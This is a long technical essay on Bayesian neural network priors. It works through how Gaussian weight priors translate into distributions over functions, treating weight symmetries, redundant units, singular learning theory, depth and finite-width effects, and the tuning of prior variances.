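Some proper priors don't distort the slopes. The slope β, the imbalance t and the sign of w₁ together determine a pair of nonzero weights, and a small area in weight space is dβ dt in these coordinates. A density of ½φ(β)q(t), where q is any probability density for t, is therefore a proper prior on the weights, and it gives the slope an exact standard normal distribution. This prior isn't invariant, since it favours some values of t over others, but the distribution of t is the same for every slope. Independent Gaussian weights favour small slopes because they allow a wider range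 of t when β is small.

The scale symmetry of normalisation layers is harmless by comparison. Zhao and colleagues show that in batch normalisation it applies to each unit separately, so the function depends only on the direction of each unit's incoming weight vector. An isotropic Gaussian vector is equally likely to point in any direction, whatever its σ, so the symmetry doesn't make any direction more likely. This is exact only without the small constant that software usually adds to avoid division by zero.

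### Redundant units

Adding more hidden units to the linear network gives it more ways to store the same slope. Let

f(x) = βx, with β = (1/√M) Σₘ uₘvₘ,

where all 2M weights are independent draws from N(0, 1). Dividing by √M keeps the variance of the slope at 1. This is Neal's scaling, written as a fixed factor in the network instead of a smaller variance for the outgoing weights.

The kurtosis E[β⁴]/(E[β²])² measures how far the slope's distribution is from normal. It is 3 for a normal distribution and higher for one with heavier tails. For a single product it is E[u⁴]·E[v⁴] = 3 × 3 = 9, an excess of 6 over the normal value. In a sum of M independent terms with the same distribution, the excess falls to 6/M, so the kurtosis is

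3 + 6/M = 3(1 + 2/M).

The formulas that Gaunt gives for averages of such products also provide the probabilities near zero and in the tails.

| Hidden units | Kurtosis | Slope within 0.01 of zero | Slope above 3 or below −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 6 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 3.6 | 0.86% | 0.61% |
| 100 | 3.06 | 0.80% | 0.31% |
| Normal distribution | 3 | 0.80% | 0.27% |

Adding a second, redundant unit to this network removes the infinite peak at zero that a single pair of weights produces. With two units, the slope has a Laplace distribution with density (1/√2) exp(−√2|β|). With 100 units, the slope's distribution is hard to distinguish from a normal distribution.

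For fixed incoming weights u, the slope is exactly normal with variance ‖u‖²/M, the average of the M squared incoming weights. Its overall distribution is therefore a mixture of normals with different variances. With one unit, the variance u² is often close to zero, giving many nearly flat lines, and occasionally large, giving very steep ones. With 100 units, the average usually lies between 0.7 and 1.3, so the normals in the mixture are nearly the same. Coulson and Wells (2026) show in *Minimaxity and Admissibility of Bayesian Neural Networks* that the nonzero outputs of a deep ReLU network at a fixed input also follow a mixture of normals.

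The extra units create new symmetries. Kobialka and colleagues point out that rotating the vectors of incoming and outgoing weights together leaves the slope unchanged, which generalises permutation. The weight settings that produce a given slope form a surface of dimension 2M − 1 in the 2M-dimensional weight space. This dimension is the same for every slope, so the additional directions do not favour any slope.

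With many units, the best setting is an even worse guide to the distribution of slopes. The sum of the products uₘvₘ is √M·β, so the smallest penalty for slope β is √M·|β|. With 100 units, this is 10 for a slope of 1 and zero for a slope of 0, so the best setting for a slope of 1 has a density about 22,000 times lower than the best setting for a slope of 0. But the density of the slope is only about 40% lower at 1 than at 0, because many more settings give a slope near 1, which largely makes up for their lower density. In this network, weight decay penalises the slope in proportion to |β|, while Bayesian averaging uses a prior whose penalty is close to β²/2.

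A similar calculation shows how much rescaling matters for a ReLU unit with several inputs. If the unit has k incoming weights and no bias, rescaling preserves the product of its outgoing weight v and the length ‖u‖ of its incoming weight vector. With independent N(0, 1) weights, this product has a kurtosis of 3(1 + 2/k), which is 9 for one input but only 3.002 for the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image. Rescaling therefore has almost no effect on the distribution of the unit's overall size when there are many inputs. The unit's output at a particular image can still be far from normal, because it also depends on the direction of the incoming weights.

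### The volume of equivalence sets

The calculation for the slope follows a general rule. When a few numbers such as β describe a family of functions, the probability density of a function is an integral over its equivalence set. Each piece of the set contributes its size times the prior density there, divided by a factor that measures how quickly the function changes as the weights move off the set.

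In the two-weight network, a short piece of a hyperbola with length ds contributes probability in proportion to ds/√(w₁² + w₂²), which equals dt. Far from the origin, a small step off the hyperbola changes the slope a lot, so the strip of weight pairs with nearly the same slope is thin there, and a long piece of the curve adds little probability.

Volume in parameter space can matter even where the density is constant. If one ReLU unit is split into two copies, with shares ρ and 1 − ρ of the squared weights, the Gaussian density is the same for every ρ. But Kobialka and colleagues find that near the settings with the smallest norm, ρ follows a symmetric Dirichlet distribution with parameters (p + 1)/2, where p is the unit's number of inputs. Every split is equally likely with one input, but with nine, ρ has a mean of one half and a standard deviation of 0.15, so very uneven splits are rare.

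The dimension of an equivalence set also affects the distribution over functions. Under a smooth prior, a tanh network almost never computes a particular function exactly, so it is more useful to consider the probability that it comes within a small distance ε of that function. If k independent directions in weight space lead away from a smooth equivalence set, and the function changes at a steady rate along each, this probability shrinks in proportion to ε^k.

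A network with two tanh units has seven weights and biases. If a function needs both units, only eight isolated weight settings produce it. Moving away from one of these settings in any of the seven directions changes the function, so the prior probability of landing within ε of it shrinks as ε⁷. If a function needs only one unit, the other can have an outgoing weight of zero, and its incoming weight and bias can then take any value. That leaves five directions that change the function, so the probability shrinks no faster than ε⁵. For a constant function, both outgoing weights can be zero, which frees four numbers, so the probability shrinks no faster than ε³. Functions that need fewer units therefore become more probable relative to the others as ε gets smaller. This may partly explain the preference for simple functions that Valle Pérez and colleagues found by sampling.

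A ReLU network can match some simple functions exactly with positive probability, at least over a limited range of inputs. Suppose the inputs lie between −1 and 1, and each unit's incoming weight u and bias a are drawn independently from N(0, 1). The unit bends at x = −a/u, which is outside the range when |a| > |u|, and this has probability 1/2. A network with two such units is therefore exactly a straight line over the range with probability 1/4. With probability 1/16, both units are inactive throughout the range and the function is constant.

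Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2021), in *Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks*, derive the exact distribution of the output at one input for ReLU networks without biases. Each of the M units in a single hidden layer is inactive with probability ½, so the output is exactly zero with probability 2^(−M), which is one in eight for three units and about one in a thousand for ten. The remaining probability is divided among smaller linear networks according to how many units are active. With ten units, five are active in about 25% of draws and only one is active in about 1%, because there are 252 ways to choose five units and only ten ways to choose one. The simplest networks therefore get little probability, and exact zeros soon become rare as the layer gets wider.

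The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed a general theory of such volumes, called singular learning theory, for models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. Let K(w) be the KL divergence from the true distribution of the data to the one that the weights w predict. For small δ, the prior probability that K(w) is less than δ behaves like

C · δ^λ · (ln(1/δ))^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and the multiplicity m is a positive whole number. A lower λ means more of the prior lies close to the truth. In an ordinary model with d identifiable parameters, λ = d/2 and m = 1. For regression with normal noise, K is proportional to the squared distance between the functions, so λ is half the exponent of ε. In the network with two tanh units, λ is 7/2 if the true function needs both units, at most 5/2 if it needs one, and at most 3/2 if it is constant.

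The slope of the two-weight network shows what m does. For a nonzero slope, the equivalence set is a smooth hyperbola with one direction leading away from it, so λ = ½ and m = 1. For a slope of zero, it consists of the two axes, w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 0, which cross at the origin. Near the crossing, both weights are small and their product is smaller still. The exponent λ is still ½, but m is 2, which adds a logarithm. For small ε, the probability of a slope within ε of zero is

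P(|β| < ε) ≈ (2/π) ε (ln(1/ε) + 1.12).

Under a standard normal prior, this probability would be about 0.80ε. The network's probability is 4.6 times as high at ε = 0.01 and about 8 times as high at ε = 0.0001. Adding a second linear unit reduces m to 1 and removes the logarithm, so the ratio approaches 1.8 as ε shrinks.

Spare units therefore have different effects in the linear and tanh networks. A single linear unit can produce any slope, so extra units don't favor flat lines over steep ones. In the tanh network, some functions need both units, while simpler ones need only one and are favored because the other is free to vary.

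The coefficients λ and m are the same for any prior with a positive, finite density around the relevant weight settings, whether it is Gaussian or uniform on a large enough box. This fits the finding that uniformly distributed weights favoured simple functions about as much as Gaussian weights did.

Watanabe's formula describes a network of fixed size as δ approaches zero. At the accuracy that matters in practice, the constant C may have more influence than λ, and C depends on the variances of the weights. Width also changes the comparison. Neal's scaling shrinks the outgoing weights of a very wide layer, so a function that relies on one large outgoing weight can become very improbable, no matter how many other units it leaves free.

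## What depth and finite width do to the distribution

Symmetries account for only part of the difference between a prior on weights and the prior it implies on functions. Each layer also transforms the previous layer's output, and these repeated transformations change the distribution over functions even if each function has only one weight setting. Some of the effects persist however wide the layers are, while others occur only at finite width and fade as the layers widen.

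### How large the outputs become

Consider a ReLU network without biases, and let q be the variance of the weighted sum that enters a hidden unit at some fixed input. The sum is symmetric about zero, so ReLU removes half of its mean square and leaves q/2. If the layer has n units and the weights leading out of it have variance σ_w²/n, each sum in the next layer has variance

q_next = n · (σ_w²/n) · q/2 = σ_w² q/2.

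With N(0, 1) weights, σ_w² equals n, so each hidden layer multiplies the variance by n/2. Noci and colleagues derive the same factor for networks of any finite width. For an input of length 1 and three hidden layers of 100 units, the output variance is 50³ = 125,000, so the standard deviation is about 354. The difference between two classes' scores has a standard deviation of 500, and softmax gives one of the two classes more than 99% of the probability in over 99% of cases. He scaling sets σ_w² = 2, which keeps the variance constant from layer to layer.

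### Why different inputs get similar outputs

Now take two inputs of equal length, and let c be the correlation, across draws of the weights, between the sums they produce in a unit. In the first hidden layer, c is the cosine of the angle between the two input vectors, so it is 0 for perpendicular inputs. In wide layers the two sums are jointly normal, and Cho and Saul published a closed form for their average product after ReLU in 2009:

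E[ReLU(z) ReLU(z′)] = (q/2π) · (√(1 − c²) + c(π − arccos c)).

Dividing by the mean square q/2 gives the correlation in the next layer:

c_next = (1/π) · (√(1 − c²) + c(π − arccos c)).

For c = 0 the correlation is 1/π, or about 0.32. It is positive because ReLU outputs are never negative, so they have a positive average. A second and third layer raise it to 0.49 and 0.60, and it tends to 1 as depth increases. The weight variance cancels out of the formula, so N(0, 1) weights and He-scaled weights give the same correlations.

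The next table uses these values in the rough two-class model from earlier, where the first class gets a share Φ(z√(c/(1 − c))) of the inputs.

| Hidden layers | Correlation between perpendicular inputs | Draws that give one class over 90% of the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.49 | 19% |
| 3 | 0.60 | 30% |
| 10 | 0.87 | 62% |
| 100 | 0.996 | 94% |

Depth alone can therefore produce draws that assign nearly every image to one class, as in the ResNet-20 check. It would also explain why Pearce and colleagues found more uneven class counts in deeper networks. Biases raise the correlation between inputs further because they add the same number to a unit's sum for every input. If the sums for two inputs have variance 1 and correlation 0, He-scaled weights and N(0, 1) biases give a correlation of (0.32 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 0.66 in the next layer, compared with 0.32 without biases.

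Parameter symmetries play no part in this. Permuting hidden units never changes the distribution over functions. The length of a Gaussian weight vector is random and independent of its direction, and in a ReLU unit it only multiplies the output. Fixing the length of every unit's incoming weights therefore removes the scale symmetry but leaves the formula for c_next unchanged.

### What skip connections and normalisation change

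A residual block adds a layer's output to its input, giving z_next = z + W·ReLU(z). The new weights W are independent of z and have mean zero, so the variances and covariances of the two parts add. With He-scaled W, each block doubles the variance, and the new correlation is the average of the old correlation c and the value a plain ReLU layer would give. Three blocks raise the correlation between perpendicular inputs from 0 to 0.38, compared with 0.60 for three plain layers. If a network has a large number of blocks, L, and the variance of each W is divided by L, the total variance grows by less than a factor of e, and the correlation ends near 0.25 however large L is. Skip connections therefore slow the rise in correlation but cannot lower a correlation that is already high in the input pixels.

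The effect of layer normalisation depends on where it is applied. It subtracts the average of a layer's units and divides by their standard deviation. Before ReLU, the average of a wide layer is already close to zero, so normalisation only rescales the units. This stops the variance from growing with each layer, although in a network with 100-unit hidden layers, N(0, 1) output weights still give scores with a standard deviation of 7 to 10. The correlation rises exactly as it does without normalisation.

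After ReLU, subtracting the average removes the positive part that all inputs have in common. With f(c) for the ReLU formula, the correlation becomes

c_next = (π f(c) − 1)/(π − 1).

The correlation between perpendicular inputs now stays at 0, and a correlation of 0.9 falls to 0.87 instead of rising to 0.91. This agrees with the class splits that Francazi and colleagues found when they moved the normalisation layers.

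### Ordered and chaotic networks

With S-shaped activations, depth can push inputs together or drive them apart. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, studied wide networks with weight variance σ_w²/n and bias variance σ_b². For tanh units, the variance q settles at a fixed value q*, often within four layers, while the correlation takes about 20 layers to settle. Its final value depends on

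χ₁ = σ_w² E[h′(√q* · z)²],

where h′ is the slope of the activation and z is standard normal. This is the average factor by which one layer multiplies the squared distance between two nearby inputs.

If χ₁ is below 1, all inputs converge and their correlation tends to 1. Poole and colleagues call this the ordered phase. If χ₁ is above 1, the network is in the chaotic phase, where nearby inputs separate and their correlation tends to some value c* below 1. Poole and colleagues also simulated networks with 1,000 units per layer, feeding in points on a circle and following the resulting curve from layer to layer. In the chaotic phase, the curve became more tangled, and its total curvature grew exponentially with depth but not with width.

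Very deep networks do not make good priors in either the ordered or the chaotic phase. Ordered ones compute almost constant functions. In chaotic ones, the correlation is close to c* for almost every pair of different inputs, so an observation is no more informative about a close neighbour than about a distant point.

The default N(0, 1) weight prior puts tanh networks far into the chaotic phase. With 100 units per layer and N(0, 1) biases, χ₁ is about 5.5 and c* is about 0.03. The same weight prior gives different inputs nearly unrelated outputs in a deep tanh network and nearly identical ones, up to scale, in a deep ReLU network. Whether the implied functions are too flat or too erratic therefore depends on the activation function as well as the weight prior.

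For ReLU units χ₁ = σ_w²/2, so He scaling lies on the border between the phases. The correlation still tends to 1 there, but the gap shrinks only in proportion to 1/depth². *Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) showed that away from the border, the distance from the final correlation shrinks exponentially, like e^(−l/ξ) after l layers. In the ordered phase the depth scale ξ is −1/ln χ₁, which is about 9.5 layers for χ₁ = 0.9 and 99.5 layers for χ₁ = 0.99.

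They then trained fully connected networks of many depths on MNIST and CIFAR-10, starting from random weights. Training worked when the depth was not much larger than ξ, and this depth limit was the same for both datasets. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, removes the border because two copies of the same input pass through different units and produce different values. These experiments used ordinary training rather than Bayesian averaging, but the starting weights came from the same kind of Gaussian distribution as the prior. The result therefore suggests that networks drawn from the prior lose most information about their inputs beyond this depth. Bayesian model comparison supports this, since the marginal likelihood of infinitely wide networks favours the border once they are deep enough, according to *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021).

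### Chains of narrow layers

In 2014, David Duvenaud and colleagues found a related problem in deep Gaussian processes, which feed the output of one random function into another. *Characterizing Deep Gaussian Processes via Nonlinear Recurrence Systems* (2020) describes how functions drawn from these priors become flat as the number of layers grows and cannot fit data. The result matters for neural networks because they are a special case of deep Gaussian processes, as *The Limitations of Large Width in Neural Networks* (2021) explains.

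The cause is easiest to see when only one number passes between layers. By the chain rule, the slope of the whole function is the product of the slopes of its layers. Suppose each layer's slope is an independent standard normal number. The product of ten such slopes has variance 1, but its typical size (the geometric mean) is only about 0.002. Most draws are almost flat at a given input, and rare steep ones account for nearly all the variance. The same effect made the two-weight network, whose slope is a product of two normal numbers, favour flat lines. When several numbers pass between layers, the function's matrix of slopes is also a product. Duvenaud's group showed that this matrix loses most of its degrees of freedom with depth, so the function responds to changes in only a few directions.

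The collapse can be avoided. *How Deep Are Deep Gaussian Processes?* (2017) proves that a composition converges to a constant if mσ²/w² is below 1, where m is the number of values passed between layers, σ the amplitude and w the lengthscale. Collapse is no longer guaranteed if every layer is connected to the original input, as Neal had already suggested. Each layer can also add a random correction to a linear function of its input, much as a residual block does. In samples shown in *Thin and Deep Gaussian Processes* (2023), this kept the correlations from saturating, whereas zero-mean layers made all points highly correlated.

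### Heavier tails with every layer

In a finite layer, the mean square of the activations varies randomly with the weights, though less so when the layer is wide. A unit's sum in the next layer is therefore a mixture of normals with different variances, like the slope of the linear network, and has heavier tails than a normal distribution.

Vladimirova, Verbeek and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Priors in Bayesian Neural Networks at the Unit Level*, proved how this accumulates in networks with ReLU-like activations, Gaussian weights and fixed widths. Apart from constants, the probability that a unit in layer ℓ exceeds a large value x falls like

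exp(−x^(2/ℓ)).

This is exp(−x²) in the first layer, as for a normal distribution, exp(−x) in the second and exp(−√x) in the fourth. A product of ℓ normal variables shows why. The product is most likely to reach x when each factor reaches about x^(1/ℓ), and the probability of that falls like exp(−(ℓ/2)·x^(2/ℓ)). *Sub-Weibull distributions* (2019) reports the same trend in a simulation with 100 layers, and *Bayesian neural network unit priors and generalized Weibull-tail property* (2021) extends the result to other weight priors.

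Units in the same deep layer also tend to be large together. Their sums before ReLU are uncorrelated but depend on the same activations from the layer below. Vladimirova and colleagues prove that the covariance between powers of different units' activations is never negative.

The theorem does not apply to tanh or other bounded activations, because their units cannot take extreme values. Layer normalisation does change the tails, although Vladimirova and colleagues remark that normalisation has no influence on them. It gives the vector of n activations a fixed length of √n, so if it comes directly before the output weights, the output at any one input is normal at every width, apart from the effect of the small constant that prevents division by zero.

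### Exact distributions at finite width

The tail theorem describes extreme values but not how far the distribution is from normal at ordinary values. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2021), in *Exact marginal prior distributions of finite Bayesian neural networks*, and Noci and colleagues independently found the exact distribution of the output at one input for networks without biases. Both groups express it with Meijer G-functions, a large family that includes the exponential function and the Bessel function K₀ of the two-weight network.

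Deep linear networks show where the extra kurtosis comes from. Scale the weights so that the output has variance 1. Each layer with n units then multiplies the size of the signal by a random factor s, where s² is the average of n squared standard normal numbers. The factors are independent, and the output is

f = z · s₁ · s₂ · … · s_H,

where z is standard normal and H is the number of hidden layers. Since E[s²] = 1, E[s⁴] = 1 + 2/n and E[z⁴] = 3, the kurtosis is

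3 · (1 + 2/n₁) · (1 + 2/n₂) · … · (1 + 2/n_H).

With one hidden layer, this reduces to the earlier formula for the slope. For ReLU layers, each factor is 1 + 5/n because the number of active units also varies.

| Hidden layers | Kurtosis, linear | Kurtosis, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| three of width 10 | 5.2 | 10.1 |
| three of width 100 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| widths 100, 2 and 100 | 6.2 | 11.6 |
| fifty of width 100 | 8.1 | 34.4 |
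| any fixed number, infinitely wide | 3 | 3 |

A single narrow layer can thus undo the effect of wide layers on either side. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan plotted this case and found that the network resembles a uniformly narrow network more than a wide one.

Most of the excess kurtosis would remain without the scale symmetry. If we fix the length of every hidden unit's incoming weights, the ReLU network with three layers of width 10 and many inputs still has a kurtosis of about 8.8, down from 10.1. This is because the direction of each weight vector relative to the signal is also random, and ten directions are too few for that randomness to average out.

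Part of the ReLU kurtosis comes from outputs that are exactly zero. The output is zero whenever any layer has no active units, so depth makes this more likely. With three units per layer, it happens in one in eight draws for a single hidden layer and in a third of draws for three.

When depth and width grow together, the limit is no longer Gaussian. Noci and colleagues set the number of layers to γ times the width and found that the moments of the output approach those of a normal variable multiplied by an independent log-normal one. The kurtosis tends to 3e^(5γ). At γ = 0.5, the log-normal factor has a median of about 0.54, so most draws are smaller than under the Gaussian limit and a few are much larger. Matching moments do not prove that the distributions match in this case, but 10,000 simulated draws from networks of width 100 with up to 50 layers agreed closely with the predicted curve.

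A common alternative to exact formulas is to start from the Gaussian limit and add corrections in powers of 1/n. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan show that these corrections miss the heavy tails at every finite order, because they only multiply the Gaussian density by a polynomial. The corrections can still be accurate for outputs outside the tails.

Both sets of exact formulas cover a single input, so they leave out the correlations between outputs at different inputs, which matter most for learning. *Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks* (2022) gives exact results for all inputs jointly, but only for linear networks. Depth helps in these networks, because wide and sufficiently deep ones with a fixed prior give the same predictions as shallow ones whose prior variance is tuned to the data. A plausible reason is that the random factors s₁, s₂, … spread the prior over many output scales,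 and conditioning on the data then selects among them.

### How close a finite network is to the Gaussian limit

Williams expected the error of the Gaussian approximation to fall as 1/√M in a layer of M units, and recent bounds confirm at least that rate in many settings. Wiederhold, Ayday and Ghoshdastidar (2026) survey these bounds and add new ones in *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence*. They measure the error by a Wasserstein distance based on the root mean square gap between a network's outputs and those of a Gaussian process, when the two are paired to make that gap as small as possible.

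Many bounds for a fixed list of N inputs hold at any depth for ReLU, tanh and similar activations. They fall as 1/√M, or as 1/M if the kernel matrix of the inputs is invertible, but their constants depend on the inputs. For networks with one hidden layer and a polynomial activation, Wiederhold and colleagues show that the total error is at most of order √(N/M). This bound is informative only if the layer has more units than there are inputs, which means over 50,000 units for the CIFAR-10 training set. Measured per input, the bound is of order 1/√M for any N.

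They use this to bound the largest gap anywhere in a bounded region, again at a rate of 1/√M. Earlier results either held only for inputs on a sphere or had slower rates, such as M^(−1/8). The new bound is still far from practical use because it requires polynomial activations and one hidden layer, and its constant grows exponentially with the input dimension. For a cubic activation and ten input dimensions, the constant contains the factor 4¹⁰, about a million, so a layer would need about 10¹² units to offset it. Real networks may be much closer to the limit than this worst-case bound guarantees.

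### Rare functions

A small average error can hide large errors in the probability of rare functions. Papagiannouli, Trevisan and Zito (2026), in *Beyond NNGP*, study outputs about √n times their typical size in networks with n units per hidden layer. The probability that such outputs, divided by √n, are close to a list of values h behaves like exp(−n·I(h)), where I(h) is the cost of h. For a Gaussian process with kernel matrix K, the cost is ½hᵀK⁻¹h. In a finite network the kernel is random, and the cost becomes

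I(h) = min over K of { ½hᵀK⁻¹h + J(K) },

where J(K) is the cost of an untypical kernel. The usual kernel has J = 0, so the network's cost is never higher than that of the Gaussian process. A rare function can become more probable if the hidden units also take an unusual form that suits it.

The linear network with one hidden layer shows the size of the effect. Let s be the mean square of its n incoming weights, which is typically 1. A slope of h√n then has the cost

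min over s of { h²/(2s) + ½(s − 1 − ln s) }.

For h = 1, the best s is 1.62, and the probability decays roughly as e^(-0.377n), compared with e^(-0.5n) under the Gaussian limit. With 100 units, h = 1 corresponds to a slope ten standard deviations from zero. Such a slope is about e^(12.3), or 200,000, times as probable under the network prior as under the Gaussian process, ignoring factors that do not grow exponentially with n. At two standard deviations, the exponents differ by less than 2% and the probabilities by a few percent.

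Vaintrob and Hänni (2026), in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, build a theory of learning on such rare events. They average the outputs of N hidden units instead of dividing their sum by √N, so typical draws shrink to zero as N grows and any fixed nonzero target is rare. They measure its complexity by

s = −(1/N) · ln P(error ≤ ε),

the prior cost per unit of approximating the target with a mean squared error of at most ε.

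For targets on d inputs that are each −1 or 1, they prove that infinitely wide networks of fixed depth can learn a family of targets from polynomially many examples exactly when s is polynomial in d. This holds exactly when networks of polynomial width can compute the targets. One direction of the proof copies each unit of a small network many times, with slight noise, inside a much wider one. The cost per unit then depends on the small network's size, not the large one's width.

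Parity is whether the number of −1s in the input is even or odd. Small networks can compute it easily, but methods with a fixed kernel, including the Gaussian limit, need more than polynomially many examples to learn it. A prior's typical draws can therefore be a poor guide to what a network can learn. Both 2026 papers obtain their learning results by giving the data more weight as the width grows, so the results do not apply directly to the ordinary posterior with a fixed noise level.

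### When the infinite-width description is good enough

*Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks* (2020) proves that, for a fixed dataset and depth, the exact posterior over functions converges to the posterior of the limiting Gaussian process as all layers widen. The Gaussian limit therefore describes predictions as well as prior draws. Deeper networks need wider layers. By the ReLU formula, the kurtosis stays within 10% of the normal value if the width is at least about 50 times the number of hidden layers, or roughly 160 units for three layers. The narrowest layer matters most, and a network with a two-unit bottleneck exceeds the 10% margin however wide its other layers are.

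Current guarantees for the limit also weaken as the number of inputs approaches the width. The limit is least suitable when the data favour functions that the prior rarely produces, because its estimates of their probabilities can be wrong by many orders of magnitude, even for a layer of 100 units. Greater width does not correct outputs that are too similar or too erratic, since the correlation formulas already assume infinitely wide layers.

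## Whether the weight prior can be tuned to give the functions one wants

A modeller can change the default prior if it gives functions that are too similar, too steep or too erratic. Wilson and Izmailov regard a badly chosen σ as a minor fault, and Tran and colleagues improved predictions by fitting two variances per layer. A modeller can also replace the Gaussian with another distribution, make the weights depend on one another, or restrict the values they may take. Some of these changes clearly affect the functions, but others have no effect.

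### Variances that change nothing

Consider a ReLU network without biases whose weights in layer l have standard deviation σ_l. Each weight is then σ_l times a standard normal number, and all the scales pass through the ReLU units to the output:

f(x) = σ₁ · σ₂ · … · σ_L · g(x),

where g is the same network with N(0, 1) weights. The induced prior therefore depends only on the product of the scales, at any width. Standard deviations of (1, 1, 1), (10, 0.1, 1) and (0.5, 0.5, 4) all give the same distribution over functions. A network with 20 layers has 20 variances to set, but together they control only how far the functions rise and fall. They cannot change the correlations between outputs at different inputs, so they cannot stop one class from getting nearly all the images.

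Biases restore some control. With one input and one hidden layer, a ReLU unit with input weight u, bias a and output weight v bends at −a/u, where its slope changes by v|u|. The four standard deviations control only three properties of the functions. The product σ_uσ_v sets how sharply they bend, the ratio σ_a/σ_u sets where the bends lie, and the output bias scale σ_b sets how far they shift up or down. In general, a network with L layers has 2L scales for its weights and biases, but only L + 1 combinations of them affect the functions.

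Small errors in the weights' standard deviation also compound with depth. If it is 10% too large in each of 20 layers, the outputs of a bias-free ReLU network are 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7, times too large. Two classes whose scores should differ by 1 then differ by 6.7, which raises the probability of the higher-scoring class from 73% to 99.9%. If the standard deviation is 10% too small, the outputs shrink to about an eighth of their intended size. In this network, the modeller can correct either error by rescaling the last layer.

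If the network has biases, a correction at the output is not enough, because the error also changes how the outputs at different inputs are related. Cutting the standard deviation of a ReLU network's weights by less than 5% lowers χ₁ from 0.99 to 0.9. Differences between inputs then survive for about ten layers instead of about 100.

The prior variance of weights w″ that feed a normalisation layer has no effect on the induced prior over functions. Changing their prior standard deviation from σ to kσ multiplies every draw of w″ by k, and the layer cancels this factor. If a normalisation layer follows every hidden layer, the only prior variances that can affect the functions are those of the output layer and of the multipliers and offsets that many normalisation layers apply after rescaling.

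Weight decay also loses its usual interpretation in such a network. In *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning*, Antorán, Janz and colleagues (2022) point out that shrinking w″ always lowers the penalty without changing the fit, and that k can approach zero but never reach it. The penalised loss therefore has no minimum, so no weight setting is most probable.

### Separate variances for groups of weights

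A change of units shows why a tanh network needs more than one prior variance. If the input is converted from metres to centimetres and the output from kilograms to grams, representing the same function takes incoming weights 100 times smaller, and outgoing weights and an output bias 1,000 times larger, while the hidden biases stay the same. When each group has its own standard deviation, dividing σ_u by 100 and multiplying σ_v and σ_b by 1,000 reproduces the old distribution over functions exactly. No single σ can do this, so under an isotropic prior the choice of units affects which functions are probable. Standardising the data makes the units less arbitrary but gives no reason to expect one σ to suit every group.

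MacKay (1992), in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, proposed using the evidence (the marginal likelihood) to choose the strength and type of weight decay. The evidence is usually highest at an intermediate prior variance, because too small a variance makes functions that fit the data very improbable and too large a variance spreads probability over many functions that do not fit.

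With a Gaussian approximation to the posterior, the best variance for a group of k weights satisfies

σ² = Σᵢ wᵢ² / γ, where γ = k − Trace(A⁻¹)/σ².

The wᵢ are the trained weights, and the matrix A⁻¹ gives their error bars. The number γ counts the weights that the data determine well. Suppose a group has 100 weights whose squares sum to 5, and γ is 20. The estimated variance is then 5/20 = 0.25 instead of the plain average, 5/100 = 0.05. The other 80 weights are left out of the count because they are small only as a result of the prior.

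The method can handle many groups of weights at once. MacKay's *Bayesian Non-Linear Modeling for the Prediction Competition* gave the weights from each input their own variance, an approach called automatic relevance determination. Here each variance has a clear meaning, because a value close to zero makes the function almost independent of the corresponding input.

The 1993 competition asked entrants to predict a building's hourly energy use from weather data. MacKay trained networks with four to eight tanh units and fitted 28 regularisation constants in each, which took about a day per network on a workstation. The entry won by a significant margin. To see how much the separate variances contributed, MacKay continued training the winning networks with only three constants. In most cases this raised the error on validation data by 5% to 30%. On the competition's test data, separate variances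 reduced the typical error for electricity from 71.2 to 64.7 and for cooling water from 0.668 to 0.642, but raised it for heating water from 0.495 to 0.532.

MacKay warns that maximising the evidence over many constants can give values that are unrepresentative of the whole distribution. Fitting the variances also uses the training outputs, so the fitted prior no longer expresses what the modeller believed beforehand. Finally, the evidence does not distinguish between variances that imply the same functions. In a bias-free ReLU network, for example, the exact evidence is equal for all settings with the same product of scales.

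Approximating the evidence adds further problems. The linearised Laplace method that Antorán and colleagues study replaces the trained network with a linear approximation and computes error bars from it. Suppose two trained networks are identical except that the weights before a normalisation layer are twice as large in the second. They compute the same function, but the second network's output is half as sensitive to changes in those weights. If all weights share one fitted variance, the two networks get different error bars. If those weights have their own variance, its fitted value is four times as large in the second network, which offsets the lower sensitivity and makes the error bars match. Antorán and colleagues therefore recommend a separate variance for each group of normalised weights. This variance keeps the approximation consistent, although it has no effect on the functions in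 the exact prior.

They also found that the approximation fails if training stops before the loss reaches a minimum, which is nearly always the case. In a small regression example, the error bars were wider than the spread of the data. To fix this, they compute the evidence at the best weights of the linear approximation instead of the trained weights.

### Which variances data can identify

In *From Shallow Bayesian Neural Networks to Gaussian Processes*, de Araújo and Gonçalves (2026) study a network with one hidden layer that mixes tanh units, in proportion w, with leaky ReLU units, which multiply negative values by a slope α. In the infinite-width limit, the network's kernel has six parameters, namely w, α and the variances of the four groups of weights and biases. They prove that no two settings of these parameters give the same kernel, provided w and α lie strictly between 0 and 1.

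This condition excludes the ordinary ReLU network, where both are 0. Its kernel is

σ_b² + σ_v² · s · s′ · S(ρ), with s² = σ_a² + σ_u²‖x‖²,

where s and s′ are the standard deviations of a unit's sum at the two inputs, ρ is the correlation between the sums, and S is the ReLU formula for sums of variance 1. Multiplying σ_a² and σ_u² by 4 and dividing σ_v² by 4 leaves every value of the kernel unchanged. Tanh units remove this ambiguity because they level off at −1 and 1, so the size of their sums matters.

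A finite dataset reveals only a small part of the kernel. De Araújo and Gonçalves explain that inputs drawn at random in many dimensions have nearly the same length and are nearly perpendicular. If each input has 80 coordinates drawn uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5, its squared length is about 6.7, give or take 0.7, and the cosine of the angle between two inputs is typically within 0.11 of zero. The covariance matrix is therefore determined, to a first approximation, by three numbers: the variance at a typical input, the covariance between two perpendicular inputs, and the rate at which the covariance rises with their inner product. Many combinations of the six parameters produce the same three numbers.

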